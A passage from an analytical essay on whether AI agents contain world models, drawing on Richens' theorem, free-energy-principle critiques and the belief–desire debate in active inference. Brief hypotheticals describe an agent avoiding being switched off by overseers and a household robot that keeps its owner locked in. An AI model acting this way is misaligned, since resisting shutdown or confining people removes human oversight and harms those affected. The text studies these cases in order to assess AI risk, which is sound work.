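The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose actions change the state of their environment. The environment itself stays the same while the goals vary. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities don't change over time. The agent sees the state directly and always makes the same choice given the same history and goal.

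The goals are instructions to do something now, reach a state at the next step, or reach it eventually. "Eventually go to the kitchen, then at the next step turn on the dishwasher" is a sequence of two sub-goals. A goal may also offer alternatives, as when a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer. The goal depth $n$ is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. An agent has failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal of depth up to $n$, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 60 percent of the time, an agent with $\delta = 0.5$ must succeed at least 30 percent of the time.

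Suppose someone wants to know the probability $P$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and can learn about the agent only by giving it goals and watching what it does. Each goal is a choice between two bets on $N$ attempts at that transition, and the agent's first action shows which bet it has taken. If it begins with $a$, it wins if the transition happens at most $k$ times. If it begins with a different action $b$, it wins if the transition happens more than $k$ times.

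With $N = 10$ and $P = 0.3$, the chance of at most two successes is 38 percent and the chance of at most three is 65 percent. A perfect agent therefore bets on "more than $k$" for $k = 0$, 1 and 2, and switches to "at most $k$" at $k = 3$. Dividing 3 by 10 gives the correct estimate of $P$, 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 might switch at $k = 2$, giving an estimate of 0.2, because its 38 percent chance of winning that bet is more than 0.6 times the 62 percent chance of winning the other, which is 37 percent.

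In general, the number of successes has mean $NP$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. Richens and colleagues prove that the switching point lies within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean. Each attempt takes two sub-goals, one to return to $s$ and take the action and one for the result. With the opening action, $N$ attempts make a goal of depth $n = 2N+1$. Dividing by $N$ to turn the switching point into an estimate $\hat{P}$ gives the error bound

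$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, an agent that matches the best possible agent on goals of depth 51 (25 attempts) gives an error of at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.10$. An agent that may succeed only half as often as the best possible one, but on goals of depth 201 (100 attempts), gives an error of at most $\sqrt{0.5/(200 \times 0.5)} = 0.071$. The less reliable agent has the lower error bound because its goals are longer. An agent that often fails at long tasks may therefore still have learned a lot about its environment.

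The guarantee is poor for rare events. If $P = 0.001$, the error bound for the second agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability, so the agent may never have learned that the event can happen. Rare events can matter a great deal for safety, and an overseer's decision to cut the power might be one of them.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

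| Mean error in the recovered probabilities | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 training steps | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 3,000 training steps | 0.097 | 0.063 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 training steps | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Longer goals help much less after depth 50. The remaining error probably reflects errors in the agents' own knowledge, since the method cannot extract knowledge that an agent lacks. Every agent also failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the method still recovered fairly accurate probabilities on average.

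These agents had world models from the start. Each one learned a model of the transitions and planned with it, but the extraction method had no access to that model. The experiments show that the method can recover an existing model. They provide no evidence that agents built without a model acquire one, and that claim therefore depends on the proof.

The proof shows that anyone who knows how such an agent would respond to these goals can work out how its environment behaves. Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show the agent uses this information to plan. So the proof supports the condition about predicting consequences much more than the condition about choosing actions by comparing their consequences.

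**Agents that look one step ahead.** The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that it can't be improved there. They consider a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the state immediately after its first action. Even if it always chooses perfectly, its choices put no limit on any transition probability. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is optimal, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell whether a given transition happens always, never or half the time. Myopic agents therefore don't need a world model to do well, though they may have one.

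### What a built agent stores

An implemented active-inference agent has an action-conditional model, its transition table, so these theorems aren't needed to show that it has one. They are more useful for systems such as large neural networks, whose internal workings nobody wrote by hand.

A built agent can also have a model that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent with a horizon of one step sees the state directly, and its preferred distribution gives "lamp on" a probability of 95 percent. In one version of its transition table, the left button turns the lamp on 90 percent of the time and the right button 60 percent. In another version, the figures are 30 and 20 percent. The agent presses the left button in both cases, because that brings the predicted observations closer to the preferred ones than pressing the right button would. Inspecting the table would show which version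 the agent has.

The 2025 theorem doesn't apply directly to most active-inference agents, which see the world through noisy observations and may choose their actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to cover both conditions. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent could meet a looser bound by tossing a coin between the two bets. It also requires the goals to be about the true states of the world, even though the agent can't see them. If the goals are about observations, the result can fail. For example, when all states look the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about how one state leads to another.

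An active-inference agent's preferred distribution is usually over observations, so the agent could reliably get the observations it prefers even if its transition table is wrong about the hidden states. Good performance is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate model than it would be for an agent with goals about the world itself.

Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps justify the assumption, made in active inference and other theories, that agents have world models. But the theorem applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of multi-step goals, and a system can persist without doing that.

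### Accuracy and scope

An agent can have a transition table that is inaccurate or incomplete. The model in Levine's pizza drone, for example, has a false entry. Small errors also add up over long plans. If a model predicts each next step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 steps of a sequence right only 36 percent of the time. This is why Chu and colleagues don't treat good one-step predictions as proof that a system can simulate.

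The scope of a world model depends on which variables it contains. A warehouse robot's model could include the exact probability of every move between the shelves but no variable for the supervisor who can cut its power. The robot would then meet the condition about predicting its own actions but fail the one about overseers. More training of the usual kind wouldn't change that, because an agent that learns by counting makes the entries in its tables more accurate without adding variables. To add one for the supervisor, the robot would have to be able to revise the structure of its model, like the evolvers that Chu and colleagues describe.

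The 2025 theorem takes the list of states as given, so it can't show that an agent's model includes overseers unless someone has already listed them. Richens and Everitt's theorem is more useful here because it recovers every variable that influences the agent's utility. If overseers affect how well an agent scores, and the agent keeps scoring well however their behaviour changes, then it must have learned how they affect its score. An agent whose designer left overseers out of its model for safety would therefore do worse wherever overseers affect its score. The theorem covers knowledge of how overseers behave, but not of how they would react to the agent.

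### Whether the table is a model in more than name

A sceptic might object that a block of numbers in a computer's memory is a model only because a programmer labelled it "transition matrix". Changing the label would not change how the program runs.

The usual reply is that altering the numbers changes what the agent does. Suppose the table gives a robot a 95 percent chance of getting through a door, and an engineer changes this to zero. If the robot plans with the table, it will now look for another route to any destination beyond the door, while its routes to other places stay the same.

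A change in behaviour isn't enough to show that the edited part is a world model. Altering $\gamma$, the number that sets how strongly the agent favours its best policy, also changes what the agent does, and $\gamma$ is not a model of anything. Editing the table is different because the agent's new behaviour would suit a world in which the door is locked, whatever the agent's goal. A program that stored ready-made routes could behave identically before the edit, but the engineer would have to rewrite each route separately to get the same result.

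Richens and Everitt report a similar test on the Othello network, in which researchers changed the internal activity that represented the board. The network's predictions changed to fit the altered position, even for positions unlike any in its training. Nobody had labelled that activity "board" when they built the network, so a programmer's label can't be what made it a representation.

Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because assuming that an agent responds well to such changes is practically the same as assuming that it has a causal model. This is a problem for a proof that takes the agent's consistency as a premise, but less of a problem for an engineer who edits the table and watches what happens, since the agent could fail the test. A program that stored a transition table but chose its actions by a fixed rule would fail, because no edit to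 the table would change its actions. If an agent plans only one step ahead, the engineer may have to check the scores as well as the choices, since a small edit can change the scores without changing which action scores best.

The objection is right about the names. An engineer could renumber the hidden states consistently in every table without changing the agent's behavior, so nothing inside the program makes "state 3" the kitchen. The connection comes from the robot's camera and a likelihood table in which state 3 makes images of the kitchen probable. The engineer can test that connection too, by carrying the robot into the kitchen and checking whether its belief moves to state 3. To run these tests on a bacterium, a biologist would first have to find the part of the cell that works as the likelihood table.

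## Whether the model is in the system or in the observer's description

Supporters of the free energy principle argue that anything with the right kind of boundary encodes beliefs about its surroundings, so a biologist can attribute beliefs to a bacterium without first finding a likelihood table inside it. If they are right, having a world model does little to separate dangerous systems from harmless ones, because almost everything has one. Realists about models hold that the beliefs are in the system, while instrumentalists hold that they belong to a description that some observer finds useful.

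### From a boundary to a belief

In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) conclude that "anything that exists is actively seeking evidence for its existence". Their argument has four steps.

1. The system has a Markov blanket, so that $p(i, e \mid b) = p(i \mid b)\,p(e \mid b)$, where $i$ stands for the internal variables, $e$ for the external ones and $b$ for the blanket.
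2. Each state of the blanket goes with an average internal state and with a probability distribution over external states.
3. An observer can pair the two, so that each average internal state stands for a distribution over external states. This is the "belief".
4. On average, the internal variables move in the direction that lowers surprise, so the belief changes as it would under Bayesian inference.

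A stone gets through the first three steps easily. Suppose $e$, $b$ and $i$ are the temperatures of the air, the stone's surface and its core, in degrees above their usual values, and that they obey

$$\dot{e} = -e + \tfrac{1}{2}b, \qquad \dot{b} = -b + \tfrac{1}{2}e + \tfrac{1}{2}i, \qquad \dot{i} = -i + \tfrac{1}{2}b,$$

plus independent random disturbances of equal size. (The single surface layer replaces the separate sensory and active variables of the full theory.) In the long run, the core and the air are independent given the surface. When the surface is 2 degrees above its usual temperature, the air is on average 1 degree above, and so is the core. An observer can therefore say that a core at +1 encodes the belief that the air is at about +1.

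The core is a poor candidate for holding this belief, however, because its temperature accounts for only a ninth of the variance in the air temperature, while the surface temperature accounts for a third. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) point out in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that the inside of a Markov blanket never predicts the outside better than the blanket does. They therefore find it unclear why the inside, rather than the blanket, should count as encoding the beliefs.

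A different problem arises with two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam, which can fall into step because each one shakes the beam slightly. If one pendulum is labeled the inside, the other the outside and the beam the blanket, the argument implies that the first pendulum infers the motion of the second. If the labels are swapped, it implies that the second infers the motion of the first, and it gives no reason to prefer either reading. The argument also leaves out most of what a pendulum does. When a pendulum swings freely in air, the swing is circulating motion, which leaves surprise unchanged. Surprise falls only because of the friction that gradually brings the pendulum to rest.

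The cell is the example that Friston and his co-authors use themselves, but it fits the mathematics least comfortably of the three.

### Whether the blanket exists

Biehl and colleagues prove that a cell's membrane is not necessarily a Markov blanket just because the inside and outside of the cell affect each other only through it. In one of their counterexamples, an internal and an external variable have no direct influence on each other, yet they keep a correlation of about 0.15 when both blanket variables are held at known values. In another, the inside and outside influence each other directly, but the blanket condition still holds.

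The blanket can fail because its present state doesn't reveal its past. Suppose a channel in the membrane opens, lets some sugar in and closes again. There is now more sugar inside and less outside, so the two sides remain correlated even when we know the channel is now closed. In the stone, neighbouring layers pull on each other equally hard, and this symmetry makes such leftover correlations cancel exactly.

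Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied the simplest systems to which the principle could apply, with linear dynamics and weak influences between the parts. They found that the principle's requirements hold only for a narrow range of parameters, and that meeting them all takes a symmetry between perception and action that would be very unusual in an organism. Living things take in food and push out waste, which usually makes them asymmetrical, so a stone may meet the requirements more easily than a bacterium does.

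Friston and colleagues accept that a physical boundary and a Markov blanket are different things, but reply that the principle applies only where a system has both. They concede that early papers did not make this explicit. They also suggest that the right structure may be common where parts affect only their immediate neighbours, as in a simple cell whose outside, sensory, active and internal variables form a chain. Biehl and colleagues had already questioned whether the names fit such a chain, because its "sensory" variables do not act directly on the inside and its "active" variables do not act directly on the outside.

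The most careful defence comes from Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*. They also grant that a boundary doesn't guarantee a blanket, and they work out when it does. For linear systems in which no circulating flow crosses the boundary, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket exactly when

$$Q_{es}\,H_{si} = 0.$$

Here $Q_{es}$ is the circulating flow between the external and sensory variables, and $H_{si}$ is the statistical dependence that remains between the sensory and internal variables once all the others are known. If every part of a large system interacts only with its neighbours, both matrices are mostly zeros, and the probability that their product is zero approaches 1 as the system grows.

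Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to check whether real systems are local in this way. Their argument makes it more plausible that blankets are common. But the parts of a stone also interact with their neighbours, so the stronger their argument is, the less we learn about a system by finding that it has a blanket.

### From correlation to inference

Even if the system has a blanket, the third and fourth steps face objections. Friston originally argued, in 2013, that the internal states would appear to encode the correct Bayesian posterior. Biehl and colleagues give counterexamples in which no suitable encoding exists. They also show that where one does exist, the encoded belief can be arbitrarily far from the posterior.

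Friston, Da Costa and Parr answer that the size of this gap doesn't matter as long as it is the same everywhere, because adding a constant to free energy doesn't change its slope. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a constant gap. They claim that one can always read self-organisation as approximating approximate Bayesian inference, which is weaker than saying that it minimises variational free energy.

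This is a reasonable defence of the principle as a description of motion, but it doesn't help much in assessing risk. A thermometer that always reads 30 degrees too high rises and falls as an accurate one does, but anyone who relies on it will dress for the wrong weather. The first of the five conditions requires a system to predict the consequences of its actions, so it matters how far its beliefs are from the truth.

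The fourth step depends on an average, and it can fail because the average rate of change of a quantity can differ from the rate of change of its average. The stone is an example. Across all moments when the surface is at +2, the air is at +1 on average, and its average rate of change is zero. But the surface is cooling by 1 degree per unit of time on average, so the air temperature one would infer from it is falling by half a degree per unit of time.

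Aguilera and colleagues argue that the derivation treats these two quantities as the same. In their weakly coupled systems, the two match only if there is no noise and the agent observes its surroundings without affecting them, which is an odd restriction for a theory of action. In their simulations, even very small amounts of noise made the two diverge.

Friston and colleagues say that the interpretation as inference holds only on average, much as neuroscientists average many brain responses to the same stimulus. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximises its reproductive fitness on average, which tells us very little about what one animal will do. Someone worried about a particular AI system needs to know what that system will do next.

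Other defenders dispute parts of the critique. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) think it misinterprets surprise and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the derivations he examines largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He accepts that the usual formulation, which assigns probabilities to momentary states, is wrong for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would recover the principle's explanatory power.

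Biehl and colleagues state that their objections do not affect work that assumes a free-energy-minimising agent from the start, as a programmer does when writing one.

### Blankets as tools and as boundaries

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) objects to the argument on philosophical grounds. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify probability calculations. In an example the paper adapts from him, a burglar or a cat may cause movement in a house, and either movement or a power surge may set off an alarm. The Markov blanket of "movement" consists of the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the power surge. Once those four are known, learning about any other variable in the model, such as a neighbour's phone call, gives no further information about whether something moved.

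The burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge are clearly not a physical boundary around the movement; they form a blanket in a particular diagram, and a diagram with other variables would have given a different one. Bruineberg and colleagues call this kind of blanket a Pearl blanket, and distinguish it from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. In their terms, a scientist who uses a Pearl blanket does inference *with* a model, while a Friston blanket belongs to an account in which the system itself does inference *within* a model. They argue that this account needs extra philosophical premises, which the success of the mathematics can't supply.

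Their paper appeared with a set of commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, and propose a continuum between the instrumental and realist readings. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) goes further than Bruineberg and colleagues, arguing that Friston blankets would not serve their intended purpose even if everyone accepted them.

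The commentary most relevant to risk is *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022). It argues that to work out the consequences of its own actions, a thinker has to represent the world, its own boundary, and how the two relate. The commentary therefore locates the blanket "in the eye of the beholder". A stone has a surface but no representation of it, while a robot with a variable for the reach of its own arm represents part of its boundary. The second of the five conditions requires this kind of self-model.

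Some leading defenders of the principle do not endorse the realist reading. *On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023), which Friston co-wrote, describes its subject as systems that "look as if" they hold probabilistic beliefs, and denies that the principle is a metaphysical statement about what things really are. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) says that descriptions of this sort may fit pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms alike, and concludes that they can't by themselves identify the systems that produce their own boundaries.

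### Making the observer explicit

One response is to accept that the observer supplies the beliefs, but to specify what the observer may supply. The philosopher Daniel Dennett did this with what he called the intentional stance. Someone could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips or from its code, but it's usually much easier to assume that the program wants to win and will choose a good move. For Dennett, a system that we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes. By contrast, saying that a stone wants to reach the bottom of a hill doesn't improve on a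 prediction based on gravity.

Martin Biehl and Nathaniel Virgo formalized a version of this idea in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022). Their observer chooses a POMDP, with its hidden states and rewards, and a map that assigns a belief to each physical state of the system. Whenever an input changes the system's state, the new belief must be the one that Bayes's rule gives, and the system's action in each state must be the best one for the belief assigned to that state. Biehl and Virgo define an agent as a system together with an interpretation that meets both conditions.

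The first test leaves the observer some freedom, but it rules out many interpretations because they don't fit how the system works. In the earlier example of the warm or cold room, one "warm" reading raises the probability of a warm room from 50 to 82 percent, and a second raises it to 95 percent. A simple switch that turns on at the first "warm" reading and stays on at the second fails the test under this interpretation, because its "on" state would have to mean both 82 and 95 percent. If the observer instead assumes a perfect sensor, "on" can mean 100 percent after both readings, and the interpretation passes.

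Trivial interpretations also pass, since a stone that only ever does one thing can be interpreted as an optimal agent in a POMDP where that thing is always best. The regulator theorem of Virgo and colleagues also allows trivial beliefs, and they treat the model as something the observer imposes on the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this relativity from beliefs to agency as a whole. They argue that nobody can decide whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, which settles four things:

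- **The boundary.** A person's stick may count as part of the person or as part of the environment.
- **The source of action.** Whether a system causes its own behaviour depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
- **The goal.** A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
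- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that maps inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, though some are more arbitrary than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but observers in every frame agree on whether two cars collide. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether a warehouse robot is an agent, but they must still agree on whether it blocked the door. If only one of their frames predicted the outcome, that is a good reason to prefer that frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention predictive power as one possible standard and trace it to Dennett.

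### What behaviour leaves open

Predictive power usually doesn't settle whether the model is in the system or in the observer's description, because many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour. Suppose a household robot locks the front door at ten every night. It may predict that an unlocked door lets burglars in, and prefer that nothing gets stolen. Or it may predict that an unlocked door lets its owner leave, and prefer that she stays. Both explanations fit the robot's behaviour so far, but they imply different responses the first time she asks it to let her out at night.

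Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general result of this kind in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner that is rewarded for doing exactly what it does. It also fits a planner that ignores its reward, and a planner that always does the worst thing according to the opposite reward. They show that these contrived-looking pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits, so choosing the simplest explanation doesn't pick out the right one.

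The formula a built agent uses to choose policies has the same ambiguity. It depends on the product $\gamma G(\pi)$, so reversing the signs of $\gamma$ and of every score $G(\pi)$ leaves the behaviour unchanged. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell an agent that seeks low scores from one that seeks high scores on the reversed scale.

Observers of people avoid this problem by assuming that people are roughly rational and want familiar things. Those assumptions may be reasonable, but the behaviour doesn't establish them, and they are less well founded for an AI system.

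Knowing the goal isn't enough either. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that maximises a known measure of success and has learned exactly how well each action works in its training environment. They ask what it will do after a change. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The change is that patients also start taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Two different models of the disease fit everything anyone has observed:

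| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the first model is right | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, if the second model is right | 80% | 40% |

An AI that has learned the first model and one that has learned the second behave identically until the new patients arrive. Then the first keeps choosing B, and the second switches to A. The data restrict the AI's estimate of B's success rate minus A's for the new patients to between −40 and +80 percentage points. That range includes both negative and positive values, so the data don't rule out either choice.

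Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out an action. Let $z$ be the condition that the change imposes on everyone, here the improved blood pressure. If the AI has no other information about a patient, the observer can be sure it won't choose A when

$$P_B(\text{success}, z) + P_A(\text{failure}, z) > 1.$$

Each term is a share of all the original patients who received that treatment. In the example the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Suppose instead that 90 percent of the original patients already had improved blood pressure, that 80 percent of all patients on B had it and recovered, and that 50 percent of all patients on A had it and did not recover. The sum is then 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the observer can rule out A.

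Neither term can be larger than the share of patients who already had the condition. If that share is the same for both treatments, it must be above one half before the observer can rule anything out. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to situations that were common, but it doesn't guarantee anything about rare ones. A real chance to avoid being switched off would probably be rare in training.

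### Attributions that predict something

Attributing beliefs or goals to a system can support a prediction about risk only if some future behaviour would show the attribution to be wrong. The preferences that an observer attributes to a stone hardly meet this standard. They come from the long-run record of where the stone has been, so if a landslide moves it, the observer computes a new record and finds new preferences. The record of a bacterium is slightly more useful, because a bacterium that has kept its interior within certain limits so far will probably return to them after a small disturbance. But this prediction comes from the record and would be just as good without the word "belief", and it doesn't cover conditions the bacterium has never met.

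The intentional stance can support predictions about new situations if the observer specifies the system's beliefs and goals in advance. Someone who says that a chess program wants to win is predicting how it will play in positions it has never faced. If the program starts giving away pieces for nothing, the prediction has failed, and saying afterwards that it wanted to lose would only redescribe the game. Such predictions are useful for AI systems, but they are least reliable in situations unlike those already observed, which include the ones that matter most for risk.

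Attributing a model to a system is better supported when the model refers to something inside the system that produces its behaviour. Friston and colleagues note that an engineer can run their argument in reverse, by writing down a generative model first and then building a system that follows it. If the household robot were built this way, an engineer could read its transition table and preferred distribution and compute its score for keeping the door locked when the owner asks to leave, even though this situation has never arisen. The score predicts what the robot will do only if the program chooses its actions from those tables, which the engineer can check by editing them and seeing whether the robot's behaviour changes.

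## Whether preferred predictions are goals

An engineer who inspects the household robot will find a preferred distribution, but it is not obvious whether this is a goal or a forecast. Active inference writes both as probabilities over observations, and some of the theory's founders have argued that a goal is only a forecast held firmly. The difference matters because forecasts and goals should respond to failure in opposite ways. If the owner gets out every night for a month, a robot that had merely forecast that she would stay in should change its forecast, while one whose goal was for her to stay in should look for a more effective way to keep her in, such as a better lock.

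### Two directions of fit

Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs have a mind-to-world direction of fit, like a map that someone should correct if it doesn't match the town. Desires have a world-to-mind direction of fit and are like a blueprint, because if a half-built house doesn't match the blueprint, the builders should correct the house.

According to the Humean theory of motivation, purposeful action requires both beliefs and desires. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, add that on this theory desires do not reduce to beliefs, and only desires move anyone to act. They use "desire" for everything from thirst to the judgement that one chess position is better than another. They also quote the philosopher David Lewis: "any values can go with any credences". Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar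 claim about final goals and intelligence.

Early versions of predictive processing did not treat desire as separate from prediction. On this account, a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking, senses that she is not, and removes the error by drinking. She could also remove it by dropping the prediction. Which she does depends on precision, the confidence she places in the prediction relative to the evidence against it. When the prediction is very precise, contrary evidence barely changes it, so only action can remove the error.

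Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, accept that on this view goals and beliefs do not differ in kind. They describe a child who sees herself as a maths whiz, discovers that she isn't that good at maths, and revises her expectations. An expectation that had worked as a goal has become an ordinary belief. An AI with goals like this would meet the fourth condition, that the goal stays fixed when circumstances change, only while it remained confident. Repeated failure would weaken the goal, and repeated success would entrench it.

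### The dark room

If prediction replaces desire, the dark room objection returns, because nothing seems to make anyone leave the room. Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who compared perfect prediction to Nirvana in 1992 but didn't mean it as an objection. Critics later made it one, and Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) responded in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Someone who stays in the room can predict "I will get more and more hungry, and then die" (Klein, quoted by Sun and Firestone (2020) in *The Dark Room Problem*), so hunger doesn't obviously drive anyone out.

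A small example helps distinguish the standard answers. An agent can stay in a dark room, where it is certain to see darkness, or go outside, where it is equally likely to find food or nothing. The agent can tell with certainty from each observation which state it is in. The scores are in nats, and lower is better.

| How the agent scores its options | Stay | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| Expected surprise under its own predictions | 0 | 0.693 |
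| Expected free energy, with darkness, food and nothing equally preferred | 1.099 | 0.405 |
| Expected free energy, with preferred probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.570 |
| Expected free energy, with preferred probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.105 | 2.303 |

The top row is the objection: an agent that minimises surprise under its own predictions stays in the room.

Van de Cruys and colleagues answer the dark-room problem by proposing that organisms are optimistic and predict good outcomes for themselves. A starving animal still predicts adequate blood sugar, so the dark room grows more surprising the longer the animal goes without food. This answer adds a list of favoured outcomes to the theory and gives those predictions enough precision that contrary evidence does not revise them.

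Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), reply that a prediction counts as optimistic only in relation to what someone wants. An optimistic ascetic might predict a day of solitary meditation where another person would predict a feast. They conclude that appealing to optimistic predictions reintroduces desires under another name. They also doubt that anyone would stay in the dark room even if a drip and a thermostat met every bodily need.

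Their other worry is that the answer could explain anything. The psychologist B. F. Skinner held that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, and the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that "reinforcement" then explains nothing. "She left because she predicted that she would leave" has the same fault. Van de Cruys and colleagues respond that once a scientist has specified an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, the theory makes definite predictions about what the organism will do. This defence works better for built agents than for people, because a designer writes down the preferred distribution before the agent acts.

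**Curiosity.** *Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) points out that an agent can accept some surprise now to predict better later. This answer adds planning ahead and a value for information. The agent in the second row of the table has no favourite outcome but still leaves, because it can find out whether there is food by going outside. Once it knows, and if nothing outside changes, both options score 1.099 and it has no reason to prefer either. Sun and Firestone similarly note that people replay favourite songs they know by heart. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry reading or rollercoaster riding in detail.

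The last two rows have the same world and the same predictions, but one agent leaves the dark room and the other stays because their preferred distributions differ. Minimizing expected free energy therefore doesn't by itself determine whether an agent seeks or avoids dark rooms. This settles the dark-room objection for a built agent, but it means that the designer has to supply the goal.

### One state or two

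Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, explain why a single kind of state can't serve as both belief and desire. A person reaching for a mug needs to represent that her hand is by her side and that she would like it to be on the mug. If she used one prediction for both, giving it enough precision to move her arm would mean giving less weight to the senses that tell her where the arm is. Yet people notice and correct a disturbed reach while they are still making it.

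Yon and colleagues also cite people with addictions, who can crave a drug they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) still treats the objection as serious.

Klein's dilemma concerns learning. A prediction that makes someone drink has to resist revision, because otherwise she could deal with her thirst by ceasing to expect water. But she has to revise it if she learns that the water is contaminated. She could instead predict that she drinks when thirsty unless the water is unsafe, but she would need further exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and countless other cases. Van de Cruys and colleagues reply that a hunger striker's social expectations temporarily have higher precision than her bodily ones. Junker and colleagues respond that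 this requires an explanation of how precision gets set that doesn't assume an inner agent who adjusts it at will.

Pessimistic predictions make the problem clearer. Sun and Firestone describe someone who expects to drink too much on a night out and asks friends to keep watch. If predictions fulfil themselves, expecting to overdrink should make this person drink more.

All these objections assume that predictions must serve as desires. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that the theory has since changed and that parts of its later mathematics function as desires. Junker and colleagues date the change to 2015, when Friston and others introduced expected free energy. Models that use it store the preferred distribution separately from the likelihood and transition tables.

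Junker and colleagues call these stored preferences desires because the agent uses them as the standard for choosing policies and because they need not change when its beliefs do. In their example, an agent that prefers to see red explores a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. The same distinction resolves the puzzle of the pessimistic drinker, whose forecast of a drunken night belongs to $Q(o \mid \pi)$ while the wish to stay sober belongs to $g$. The mismatch between them gives the drinker a reason to ask friends for help.

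Supporters of active inference disagree about whether desires are distinct from beliefs. Junker and colleagues quote a 2022 textbook, co-written by Friston, in which an agent's preference becomes "simply a belief about what it expects to do". But in *Active Inference* (2026), Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, hold that the framework explicitly preserves the distinction. In *Born to act* (2025), Krupnik considers the distinction unnecessary and analyses desire as a hierarchy of inferences.

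For built agents, Junker and colleagues have the better case. The textbook uses "belief" in the technical sense, and the direction of fit of such a belief depends on how the program uses it. An engineer can check this with the same kind of editing test as for the transition table. If she changes $g$, the agent makes the same predictions as before but heads somewhere else. Testing the program can't show whether brains keep a separate store of preferences, which is a question for neuroscience.

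### From utilities to probabilities

If $g$ works as a desire, one can ask how it compares with the utility function that economists use for the same purpose. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) equates the incentive value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, which gives

$$u(o) = \ln g(o), \qquad g(o) = \frac{e^{\beta u(o)}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\beta u(o')}}.$$

The first formula is the translation given earlier, and the second reverses it, up to an added constant, when $\beta = 1$. A larger $\beta$ concentrates the preferred distribution on the best outcomes. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* (2014) uses a function of the second form to derive preferences from the returns an agent can earn.

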